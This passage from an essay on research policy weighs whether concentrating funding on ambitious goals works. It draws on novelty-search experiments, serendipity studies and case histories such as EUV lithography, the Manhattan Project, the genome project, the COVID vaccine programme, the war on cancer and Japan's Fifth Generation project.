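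The industry kept its goal despite these problems, but missed its timetable. In the late 1990s it expected to use EUV for chips of the 65-nanometre generation, but it reached that generation in the mid-2000s without EUV. A 2006 prototype took 23 hours to print one wafer. Factories adopted the method around 2018 and 2019, for the 7-nanometre generation, about six generations late. By 2022 a machine could print up to 200 wafers an hour, 4,600 times the prototype's rate.

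This history weakens the argument that unforeseen obstacles are a reason not to concentrate effort. Nobody would have studied how tin droplets foul a mirror without first trying to build a bright EUV lamp. The project revealed the problem and then paid chemists to deal with it. A dispersed research system might have produced better lasers, mirrors and vacuum chemistry, but nobody in it would have had much reason to make them work together. The obstacles are a strong reason to fault anyone who promised a delivery date in 1998, but a much weaker reason to fault those who kept funding the project.

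Persistence with EUV looks wise because EUV succeeded, but chip makers also spent heavily on lenses for 157-nanometre light. In 2001 physicists discovered that calcium fluoride, the crystal needed for these lenses, bends light of that wavelength by different amounts depending on the light's direction. Within a few years the industry had dropped the method and found ways to extend the use of 193-nanometre light. A planner in 2001 would have had trouble telling which of the two projects deserved more patience.

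The EUV programme also benefited from the fact that the layered mirror already existed. If Kinoshita had started twenty years earlier, he would have had to invent it himself or wait for someone else to. Bringing in people from another field helps only if that field has already developed something useful, so the critics' worry about neglecting other research still applies.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

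A project can overcome every obstacle and still leave people unsure what the result is good for. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg argues that an invention's uses are as hard to foresee as whether it will work. His best example is the laser. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, did much of the early work on it, but its patent lawyers at first declined to apply for a patent on the grounds that light had never been important to communications. The best transatlantic telephone cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations, while the first to use lasers and optical fibre, in 1988, could carry 40,000.

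The lawyers' mistake was understandable. Optical fibre existed in the early 1960s, but not in a form suitable for telephone calls, and without suitable fibre the laser was of no particular use to a telephone company. To see the laser's value, they would have had to foresee progress in optical fibre and imagine combining the two. Rosenberg adds that new inventions usually begin in a primitive state. The early computer ENIAC had 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long, so the head of IBM may have been right to see little demand for such machines. People also tend to think of a new technology as a supplement to the old one. In the 1830s, they expected railways to feed traffic to the canals.

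Experts can also see obstacles that are not there. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that an aircraft gas turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing engines weighed slightly over one. Within a year the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The obstacle premise covers the unforeseen problems that make some plans too optimistic. It leaves out unforeseen solutions, which make some objections too pessimistic.

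Rosenberg concludes that an early commitment to one large project is likely to be wasteful. He recommends that governments decide in stages and support a range of alternatives, and he criticises postwar American energy policy more for neglecting everything else than for backing nuclear power. This advice still allows concentrated effort on a function, such as cheap energy, as long as several technologies compete to provide it. He also observes that one invention often sets off a search for complementary ones. Hughes saw much the same process in electric power.

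Rosenberg's evidence is, as he says himself, a collection of anecdotes. He chose them from the most important inventions of the century, whose uses spread furthest and were therefore hardest to predict. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, commenting on the paper, remarked that anyone can have fun collecting failed predictions. A fair test would also count the inventions that people used exactly as their makers intended.

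Uncertainty about uses barely affected the EUV programme, whose backers started with a use and looked for the means. It is a bigger problem when choosing a key technology to target, because the choice requires guessing at the technology's uses. In 1960, someone looking for the key technology of telecommunications could easily have passed over the laser.

### Accidents with and without a goal

Serendipity means making unexpected and beneficial discoveries. Critics of targeting often cite it, assuming that such discoveries come mainly to researchers who are free to explore. In *Serendipity*, Ohid Yaqub (2016) examined how people use the word. He started with the notes of the sociologist Robert Merton, who collected stories of such discoveries for decades, and sorted the discoveries by whether the researcher was pursuing a goal and what problem the discovery turned out to solve.

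| Type | Was there a goal? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Eduard Buchner, trying to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation, found in 1897 that yeast extract without living cells still ferments sugar |
| Mertonian | Yes | The intended problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear, after years of trying to make rubber withstand heat, let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
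| Bushian | No | An existing problem | Constantin Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar in 1879, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and discovered saccharin |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that arose later | Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask in 1903 that cracked but held together because of a dried film inside, and later used the effect to make safety glass for cars |

Buchner and Goodyear were both doing targeted research. Goodyear even found what he was looking for by accident, and he probably would not have been heating rubber and sulphur if he had not been looking for it. Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research.

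The classification doesn't show how common each type is, because people collect such stories for their charm. Merton thought many of them were exaggerated or apocryphal. People also now use the word "serendipity" very broadly. Some writers apply it to Paul Ehrlich's syphilis drug Salvarsan, though a funder could reasonably call that persistence, since the drug was the 606th preparation in a deliberate search.

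In *Serendipity in Science*, Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (2023) studied chance encounters on a large scale. In the 1980s scientists still found articles by walking along library shelves. North American libraries generally shelved journals alphabetically by title, but journals with an organisation's name in the title were shelved under that name. New cataloguing rules ended this exception, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* moved from A to J. A doctor looking for it there would pass different journals, many on unrelated subjects. Out of 9,750 journals, the researchers identified 601 that the rules affected, and they followed about 2.4 million publications by scientists at 115 universities.

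After the move, scientists became 1 to 5 percentage points more likely to cite a journal they had never cited before, from a base of 69 per cent. Their papers did not become more innovative on average, as measured by the disruption score, but the effect differed between scientists. Those who had cited most widely outside their main field became about 8 per cent more likely to publish a disruptive paper than those who had cited most narrowly. Scientists who had published mainly in one field relied more on journals they already knew.

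The study is ingenious, but its result is less certain than the size of the effect suggests. Nahm and colleagues knew the exact year of the change for only 49 of the 115 libraries and assumed 1981 for the others, though they got similar results without the assumed dates. Nearly nine in ten universities count as having changed in 1981, so anything else that began to favour widely read scientists around that year could produce the same pattern. If the finding is right, managers of a concentrated project have a reason to hire some people with broad interests, because chance encounters alone did not help the average scientist.

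### How often research leaves its plan

Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, measured how often grants lead to results in areas nobody had planned for. The NIH labels each grant with categories of disease or research, about six on average. The researchers trained a program to assign these categories to papers, then compared more than 1.2 million papers and grants in pairs, covering over 90,000 grants. In 70 per cent of the pairs, the paper had at least one category that its grant lacked. Some categories are almost the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health". Merging similar categories lowered the figure to 58 per cent.

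These figures exaggerate how far research departs from its grant, because a paper counts even if it has only one category that the grant lacked. With the merged categories, about two-thirds of an average paper's categories were also on its grant, and only 11 per cent of papers had none in common with it. An "unexpected" category may not have surprised the scientist, since a short grant summary leaves out much of what an applicant has in mind. The program also makes mistakes, although two experts who checked 38 pairs by hand mostly agreed with it.

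Grants that answered a call for research on a chosen problem were slightly more likely than others to lead to papers in unexpected categories, while research on diseases and patients was less likely to. Asking for work on a particular problem therefore does not seem to prevent unexpected results. This fits the earlier finding that companies' patents cite solicited and unsolicited grants at similar rates.

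The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* reports on more recent interviews with 21 biomedical researchers in several countries, whose work often changed direction between the grant and the publication. The interviews suggest that the reasons included lucky accidents, failure and curiosity. Twenty-one people are too few to show how often each occurs, but failure deserves more attention than it gets in stories of serendipity. A team whose first approach has failed may appear to have abandoned its original goal when it is still trying to reach it.

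If research often departs from its plan, funders might do better to plan less of it. In *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature*, the astrophysicist Abraham Loeb (2012) proposes that they give about 20 per cent of their money to research in leading centres without setting any goals. He recalls that in the early 1960s a panel advised NASA against an X-ray telescope because it expected the telescope to detect only stars like the Sun. About a decade later, an X-ray satellite detected galaxy clusters, black holes drawing in matter and much else the panel had not expected. Loeb still wants funders to support projects with goals, and he cites the search for the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in the 1960s, as one that succeeded.

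Loeb gives no calculation for the 20 per cent, and some of his examples support the opposing view equally well. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered the radiation left over from the Big Bang while trying to reduce the noise in an antenna, a narrow technical goal. Loeb also credits the laser to the freedom that Bell Labs gave its scientists, but the company's lawyers still did not see what the laser could be used for.

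Keeping some money uncommitted makes sense within a concentrated project too. The EUV companies, like the missile programmes in the Hindsight study, could pay for knowledge they had not planned to need. A project that assigns its whole budget on the first day cannot pay for such knowledge, even if it has chosen its goal well.

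## When aiming at a goal makes it harder to reach

Loeb would leave about a fifth of research money without a goal. The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman go much further in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that measuring progress toward an ambitious goal makes people less likely to reach it, because the steps that lead to the goal do not resemble it. *Review Essay* (2026), a discussion of the book, gives the example of the vacuum tube. Engineers first used vacuum tubes to detect radio signals. Someone who wanted to build a computer in the early 1900s would have had no reason to work on them, although the early computer ENIAC later depended on them.

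On this view, a funder who aims at a goal would do worse than chance, because by following the measure of progress they would direct money away from the work that the goal depends on. This goes beyond the strong reading of the foresight premise. Stanley and Lehman came to this view through experiments with search algorithms, which other people can repeat and vary.

### Dead ends close to the goal

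A search problem is *deceptive* if steps that seem to bring the goal closer lead away from any route that reaches it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder as people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they must push their fingers together, which at first seems to make things worse. In practice, Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that rewards progress toward the goal will not reach it in a reasonable time. Deception therefore depends on both the goal and the measure of progress. Someone who judged progress by how loose the trap felt, instead of by how far apart their fingers were, would soon get out.

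In their main experiment, a small neural network steered a simulated robot in a maze, using sensors for nearby walls and a rough compass pointing to the goal. An evolutionary algorithm started with simple networks, kept those with the highest scores and made altered copies of them, gradually adding parts. In the goal-directed version, a network scored higher the closer the robot was to the goal, in a straight line, when time ran out. The maze had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored well.

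*Novelty search* changes only the score. The program describes each robot's behaviour, in this case by the place where it stopped, and compares it with the behaviour of the current robots and of an archive of earlier ones. The score of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops in a familiar corner, with neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away, scores 2. One that stops in an unexplored corridor, with neighbours 20, 30 and 40 units away, scores 30, even if it is farther from the goal. Robots with high scores reproduce, and the most novel also enter the archive. As more robots stop in the corridor, scores there fall, and only robots that stop somewhere else score well. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

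| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

In the medium maze, goal-directed search succeeded every time but needed about 56,000 trials on average, while novelty search needed 18,000. Novelty search also did better in a second experiment, in which the networks had to make a two-legged robot walk.

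Goal-directed search did much better than random selection in the medium maze and about as badly in the hard maze, so these results don't show that aiming at a goal is worse than chance. They fit a more moderate claim in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, that the more ambitious a goal is, the less information the measure of progress provides.

Novelty search also relied on the experimenters' knowledge of which differences mattered. When they described behaviour only by a robot's distance from the goal, robots in opposite parts of the maze could count as the same, and the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The description did not have to be precise, though. When they divided the maze into 16 squares and ignored differences within each square, the search was about three times slower but still worked.

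Removing the outer walls did far more damage, because a robot could then earn a high score by wandering off into empty space in a slightly new direction, without learning anything about mazes.

### Pictures that nobody set out to make

Stanley and Lehman's other main example is Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. It showed each visitor 15 pictures and bred new ones from those the visitor liked. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. A small neural network produced each picture by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its shade or colour, and breeding altered the network. One line of descent went from a crescent, through shapes like a doughnut and a dish, to a convincing skull in 74 generations. The users chose the earlier pictures because they liked them and weren't trying to produce a skull.

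In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Woolley and Stanley tested whether the same software could produce such pictures when they were set as the goal. They replaced the users with a score for how closely each candidate matched a chosen picture. Each generation had 150 candidates instead of 15, and each run could last 30,000 generations.

| Target picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
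|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Even the successful runs produced clumsy networks. Those for the Crescent used about 20 functions on average, while the original used 7.

The score might have been a poor measure of resemblance, so Woolley and Stanley tested it. They gave the program the right wiring for the Simple picture and let it adjust only the connection strengths, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a better measure would have made the more difficult pictures even harder to reach. The ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate score would have penalised them more heavily.

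A more serious problem is that Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull after it had turned up. They acknowledge that a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch, and that users who came to the site with a definite picture in mind were often frustrated. A fairer comparison would also count how many pictures each search examined. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) has records of 9,758 published pictures, and the average session lasted a little over 20 generations. At 15 pictures a generation, users looked at about three million pictures in all, while a single goal-directed run examined up to 4.5 million. The users found thousands of pictures that somebody liked, including the Skull. Undirected search therefore did very well at finding something good, but there is no evidence that it would have done well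 at finding a skull. That is enough for someone who wants faster progress in general, but not for someone who needs a particular invention, such as a machine for counting a census.

Having no goal is not enough either. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing its human users with AI models that interpret images. In their judgement, the pictures people had bred were more diverse and evocative than the models', and people took bolder steps, for instance from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. Human taste evidently accounts for part of the success that Stanley and Lehman credit to the lack of an objective.

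### Reaching the goal with nothing to build on

Gradient descent, a different method of aiming at a target, does reach the Skull. It repeatedly calculates how to adjust every connection in the network to bring the picture slightly closer to the target. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the original network's wiring into regular layers, then used gradient descent to produce a virtually identical skull. The failure in 2011 therefore came from the combination of target and search method, not from having a target at all.

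But the two networks work very differently inside. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers and both halves of the face share it. Changing a single connection can open the mouth or make one eye wink while the rest remains a skull. In the trained copy, separate parts of the network produce the two halves, which become symmetrical only in the last layer, and changing a connection usually just distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the first arrangement a *unified factored representation* and the second a *fractured entangled representation*. They think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. Picbreeder's users found symmetry between generations 20 and 36, well before the skull appeared, and later pictures inherited it.

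If technologies behave in the same way, a programme could deliver the machine it promised and still produce few stepping stones. That would be a serious objection to targeting a key technology, since people choose one for the advances they expect to follow. But Kumar and colleagues describe their pictures as a toy domain and allow that more data, different networks or different training might remove the problem.

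Two later studies make the idea more credible but weaken the case against goals. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on one part of a picture, such as the skull's mouth, and measured the damage to the rest. The damage was much smaller in the Picbreeder networks than in the goal-trained ones. Most of the changes came from varying the Picbreeder networks, which could have favoured those networks, but the advantage also appeared with an open mouth and a smaller nose made with an image-editing program. It disappeared when the change was an X painted across one side of the skull, so a well-organised design makes only some changes easier.

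*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a network better organised while still training it towards a target. The researchers added a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress as well as for matching the picture. The first network's internal patterns became much more regular. In a separate test on arithmetic, networks trained with the best version of the method learned to solve unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps as with ordinary training. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that open-ended search may not be necessary. In engineering, the equivalent might be to require reusable parts as well as a working machine.

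### From mazes to research programmes

Stanley and Lehman treat invention as another search through a very large space, and their historical examples are stories like that of the vacuum tube. These stories have the same weakness as Burke's chains, because each is traced back from a known success. The experiments don't have that weakness, but their algorithms search much more simply than people do.

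The goal-directed program in the maze measured only how close each robot had come to the goal and had no way to determine why a robot got stuck. An engineer can reason backward from the goal. The developers of extreme ultraviolet printing started from the light they wanted to use and deduced that they would need mirrors, a vacuum and a new kind of mask, none of which resembles a computer chip. A stepping stone that looks nothing like the goal can therefore still be easy to identify, as long as somebody understands how the two are connected. Nobody in the early 1900s could have traced such a connection from the computer to the vacuum tube, so the argument still holds where that understanding is missing.

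People can also keep several routes open. A comment on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to A*, a standard method for finding a path. For each route, A* adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance remaining, then continues with the route whose total is lowest. It can therefore aim at the goal and still leave a dead end by going back to an earlier branch. The comparison is not quite fair to Lehman and Stanley, because their program had to discover a network that could steer, not just a path across a map. But a research programme can do something similar by continuing work on its second-best approach, as the director of Project Hindsight recommended.

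Another remedy is to change the measure of progress. *Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) tested this on the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit all 64 squares exactly once. The puzzle is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may be nothing like a complete tour. The program counted the squares visited in each region separately, rather than across the whole board. To choose a parent for the next generation, it took the regions in random order and, at each one, kept only the remaining candidates that did best there. A candidate could therefore be chosen for excelling in one corner even if it did poorly elsewhere.

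With 16 or 64 regions, this method found longer tours than MAP-Elites, a leading algorithm that preserves variety by keeping the best example of each kind of behaviour. It also solved a deceptive maze sooner. MAP-Elites generally did better when the task was to reach as many parts of a maze as possible. Arthur and Polak had to know in advance that their program needed a reward for the full adder before it could build larger adders. Boldi and colleagues only had to know how to divide the board, not what the intermediate steps would be. The equivalent for a research funder would be to support the best work on each part of a problem, even when the complete system performs badly.

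Much of the work on search algorithms now combines a goal with variety. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) cites many experiments in which methods like MAP-Elites found a better solution than methods that looked only for the best one. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) adds that variety alone is not enough when the space has no boundary, as in the maze without outer walls. The space of possible technologies is far larger than any maze, and most of it is unpromising.

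Stanley and Lehman know about this difficulty. According to *Review Essay*, they have tried requiring every result to meet a minimum standard, and they recommend that people follow what they find interesting. That is sensible advice for experienced scientists, but their sense of what is interesting probably includes a guess about where the work could lead, so following it still relies on some foresight.

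### Which goals are too ambitious?

They also exempt modest goals, which they agree people reach all the time. The two kinds of goal are hard to tell apart. *Review Essay* uses the example of the Moon. In 1865 Jules Verne imagined firing people there from a giant cannon, and nobody could have listed the steps actually needed. A century later NASA had the same goal and still faced large unknowns, but it could now see the stepping stones and break much of the work into engineering problems.

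If "ambitious" means that nobody can see how to reach the goal, the claim that ambitious goals are hard to plan for is nearly true by definition. It becomes useful only with a test that planners can apply beforehand. One possible test is whether specialists can name the intermediate steps and say how they would check each one. This would have ruled out planning a trip to the Moon in 1865 and probably allowed it in 1961. The test can fail, since the planners of the missiles in the Hindsight study also believed they had all the knowledge they needed.

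Alphabet's research company X, which looks for radical technologies to solve large problems, relies on distinguishing between the two kinds of goal. Phil Watson, who led the team that evaluated its early ideas, largely agrees with Stanley and Lehman about detailed plans in *How Chasing After Nothing Accelerates Innovation* (Watson, 2018). When an idea fails, his team may use it as the starting point for a related one, and it may change an idea several times before finding a concept worth pursuing. But the team keeps the broad objective of solving some of the world's most pressing problems, drops hopeless ideas as soon as it can, and moves from planning to engineering once it has a suitable concept. This is one manager's account and doesn't report how often the method works, but it shows that someone persuaded by much of Stanley and Lehman's book still found goals useful at the beginning and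 end of a project.

### Asking a distant question on purpose

A distant goal can be a liability, but it can also help people working on something nearer. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models research as a choice among questions arranged along a line. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so each discovery improves people's guesses about the questions around it. The answers follow a Brownian path, a randomly wandering curve, and uncertainty about them grows with distance from what people already know.

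Suppose the variance of a guess grows by one for each unit of distance from a single known answer. The guess for a question 4 units away then has a variance of 4. If someone discovers another answer 8 units from the first, the question lies halfway between two known answers. For a question at distances a and b from the answers on either side, the variance of the guess is ab/(a + b), so it falls to 4 × 4/8 = 2.

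The immediate benefit of a discovery is greatest at an intermediate distance from existing knowledge. A very close discovery allows precise guesses about the questions in between, but there are few of them. When the discovery is very distant, there are many such questions, but guesses about those in the middle remain vague. Carnehl and Schneider define a *moonshot* as research on a question further from existing knowledge than the distance that maximises the immediate benefit.

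A moonshot can still be worth funding because it helps the researchers who come after it. With the distant answer known, they can work from both sides of the gap. This makes their searches easier, so they put in more effort and succeed more often. In the model, these later gains outweigh the early loss if the funder is patient and the cost of research is neither very low nor very high. This may be because researchers need little help when research is cheap, and few of them will fill the gap when it is very expensive. The funder also has to promise a reward for success, because covering researchers' costs, even completely, would not persuade them to choose such a distant question.

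Carnehl and Schneider illustrate the model with proteins. Proteins with similar chemical sequences usually have similar shapes, and a public database holds more than 150,000 shapes determined by experiment. Finding the shape of an unusual protein may have little immediate use, but it helps predict the shapes of proteins that lie between it and the familiar ones.

This seems to contradict Stanley and Lehman because Carnehl and Schneider make a different assumption about stepping stones. They assume that researchers can attempt any question at any time, though distant questions take more effort. Intermediate answers reduce that effort, but nobody has to find them first. In a deceptive problem, however, the intermediate steps are necessary, and no reward would have enabled Verne's contemporaries to skip them.

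The model also assumes that people know how far apart questions are. This is reasonable for proteins, but it rules out the hidden connections between fields that critics of targeting emphasise. In the model, a moonshot helps people only if it succeeds, because knowledge consists entirely of answers that researchers have found. Watson's team would probably object, since it uses its dead ends as starting points for new ideas.

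## What concentrated research programmes have achieved

Some of the largest programmes that concentrated people and money on one goal succeeded and others failed, and the amount they spent does little to explain the difference. If concentrating effort in this way were self-defeating, most of them should have failed.

### The atomic bomb

The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times an early estimate that covered spending only to 1944. In its peak year it took 0.4 per cent of US GDP.

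Physicists already knew that a neutron can split a uranium atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. But they didn't know how much material a bomb would need. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked how accurate the estimate was, and the scientists told him it was correct within a factor of ten. Groves compared his task to catering for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

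*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how Groves dealt with this by paying for several solutions at once. One possible material was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate. The other was plutonium, which reactors produce and chemists can separate more easily, but which nobody had identified until 1941. The Los Alamos laboratory also worked on two designs. In the gun design, ordinary explosives fire one piece of material into another to form a mass large enough for a chain reaction. In the implosion design, explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. The gun had priority because its engineering was familiar, and a small group studied implosion as a backup.

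In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. The atoms split spontaneously five times as often as in earlier samples, which had come from a cyclotron. Plutonium that stays in a reactor for long absorbs extra neutrons, and some of it becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously much more often. In a gun, this splitting would start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had met, and the bomb would fizzle. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July. The uranium plants were also far behind schedule, so the project had no usable design for a plutonium bomb and not enough uranium for a uranium gun.

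Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised it around implosion within two weeks. Implosion was more a problem of hydrodynamics and explosives than of nuclear physics, because the plutonium had to collapse with perfect symmetry, which nobody had achieved before. The laboratory tested a working implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, one day less than a year after it abandoned the gun design.

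The solution to the uranium problem came partly from outside the project. Philip Abelson had been developing another separation method, thermal diffusion, for the Navy. The project's leaders had initially rejected it as less promising than its rivals. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly and then feeding the product into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant, and by the following spring three methods that had begun as competitors were working in sequence.

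This is a clear case of concentrated effort overcoming an obstacle that had wrecked the original plan. The obstacle was not a complete surprise, since the chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium-240 was likely to form, according to the Department of Energy's history of the project. The episode also gives critics of targeting some support, as Abelson's method was available only because the Navy had kept funding research that the main programme had ruled out. If Groves had taken over all such work in 1942 and closed the weaker options, he would have had to start thermal diffusion from nothing in 1944.

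Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, later used the project as an example of why running several approaches at once can be worthwhile. They concluded that the benefit of adding another approach falls quickly after three or four. If each approach independently has a 50 per cent chance of success, the second raises the chance of at least one success from 50 to 75 per cent, but the fifth raises it only from 94 to 97. Lenfle adds that the project's leaders not only chose among approaches but also combined them and added new ones along the way.

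### A genome and a vaccine

The Human Genome Project had an easier start. It aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. When it began in 1990, biologists had been reading DNA with Frederick Sanger's method for 13 years, and machines had recently automated part of the work. Biologists mainly lacked a way to read DNA cheaply enough. The task was also easy to divide, because laboratories in different countries could each take a chromosome or part of one.

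Many biologists objected that the Human Genome Project would take money from smaller grants, a smaller-scale version of the critics' conclusion that concentrated programmes starve other research. In 1998 a private company, Celera, began competing with the project, using a faster method of assembling the sequence, and the public laboratories sped up in response. The project finished in 2003, two years early and slightly under budget, although about 8 per cent of the genome remained unread until 2022.

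The genome was also a key technology. The advances people expected from it have been harder to schedule than the sequencing itself, because planners could count the letters left to read but not the steps remaining before a cure for diabetes. President Bill Clinton said in 2000 that the genome would transform the treatment of most diseases, but most common diseases turned out to involve many genes, each with a small effect. The sequence has nonetheless become a basic tool of biology.

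Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. It spent well over $10 billion, mainly on six vaccines of three types. It also paid companies to start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, much as Groves had built factories before the research was complete. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The programme delivered far fewer doses by January than planned.

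Both of the first vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The vaccine instructs the body's cells to make the virus's spike protein, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Three of the components had separate origins:

- **Modified RNA.** Ordinary synthetic RNA sets off an inflammatory reaction. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 that changing one of its building blocks prevents much of this. Karikó had spent years failing to win grants for work on RNA, and hoped to use it for treatments as well as vaccines.
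- **Fat droplets.** RNA falls apart quickly in the body and cannot easily enter cells. Chemists had developed tiny droplets of fat to carry it, largely for drugs that switch genes off. The first such drug, for a rare nerve disease, reached the market in 2018.
- **A stable spike.** The spike protein changes shape easily, and the immune system needs to see the shape it has before infection. Researchers working on earlier coronaviruses found that two small changes to the protein would hold it in place.

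This case supports the critics' distance premise. A government that had set out in 1990 to prepare for a coronavirus would probably not have paid for gene-silencing drugs. But by 2020 all three components existed, so a concentrated programme could use them without having foreseen them. The third component also came from targeted work, since some of the researchers were preparing for new coronaviruses.

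Warp Speed doesn't deserve all the credit for the Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna began testing its vaccine in people two months before the programme existed. Pfizer, whose vaccine was the first authorised, took no federal money to develop it, although it had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion.

In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing within about two years. Four decades later, after several large trials, regulators had still not approved one. Researchers knew that the immune system could defeat the COVID-19 virus because most people recover from it, but almost nobody clears an HIV infection naturally, so HIV vaccine designers had no successful immune response to copy.

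### Cancer and thinking machines

When President Richard Nixon called for a campaign against cancer in 1971, he compared it to splitting the atom and landing on the moon. He asked for an extra $100 million to begin with, according to ONS Voice, and signed the National Cancer Act that December. Some enthusiasts promised a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976, according to The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021). By the end of the campaign's first decade, the National Cancer Institute's annual budget had grown from under $200 million to $1 billion.

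No general cure followed. The US cancer death rate did not peak until 1991, twenty years after the act. By 2023 it had fallen by 34 per cent, according to the American Cancer Society (2026). *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the decline largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, and estimates that it has prevented 4.8 million deaths. The research campaign deserves credit for part of the decline, but the fall in smoking did not require a new understanding of tumours.

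Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute, said that people often asked why the war on cancer had progressed more slowly than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, according to the Cancer History Project. The most likely reason is that researchers in 1971 understood cancer far less well than physicists in 1942 understood fission. The institute's *The 1971 National Cancer Act* acknowledges that the biology of more than 100 types of cancer proved far more complex than expected. Researchers learned only later in the 1970s that damage to the body's own genes can drive a tumour. Targeting became more productive once they understood a particular fault. The drug imatinib, approved in 2001, blocks the abnormal protein that causes one form of leukaemia, and has turned a usually fatal disease into one that most patients can live with for decades.

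Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* reports that many leading scientists opposed the campaign because they feared it would draw attention from other research. In practice, much of the money paid for basic biology, which had benefits well beyond cancer. A statement in The Cancer Letter (2025) credits the campaign with helping to create the biotechnology industry and providing knowledge and tools that let researchers quickly identify the AIDS virus. Most of the sources for these claims have ties to the institute or to cancer research, so they are not neutral, but the grant studies found similar spillovers from health research in general. The campaign therefore did badly at producing a cure by a set date but much better at supporting biology.

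Japan's Fifth Generation project took a narrower approach. From 1982 to 1992 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, on computers that were supposed to reason, converse and translate. It chose *logic programming*, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine derives what follows. Given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's parent, the machine can derive that Aiko is Chie's grandparent.

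Japan's Fifth Generation computer project measured progress in logical inferences per second. It aimed for at least 100 million, thousands of times more than the machines of the day could perform, and its final parallel computers reached about that speed. But faster deduction did not make computers good at conversation or translation, which depend on a huge amount of knowledge that nobody knew how to write down as rules. Ordinary commercial computers also improved so quickly that few customers wanted special machines for logic. The trade ministry that funded the project eventually gave the software away.

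The engineers nearly reached their target for speed, but the project's aim was intelligence. In Stanley and Lehman's terms the problem was deceptive, because speed could increase without bringing intelligence any closer. Groves had dealt with uncertainty by funding rival approaches, whereas the ministry committed itself to one. The project did train a generation of Japanese computer scientists, and it was too small to have deprived the rest of computing of resources. Its failure is therefore evidence against committing early to one method, a narrower conclusion than critics usually draw.

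### What wartime research left behind

Two studies of American research during the Second World War compare the fields and places that received money with others that did not. These comparisons come closer than individual stories to showing what would have happened without a programme.

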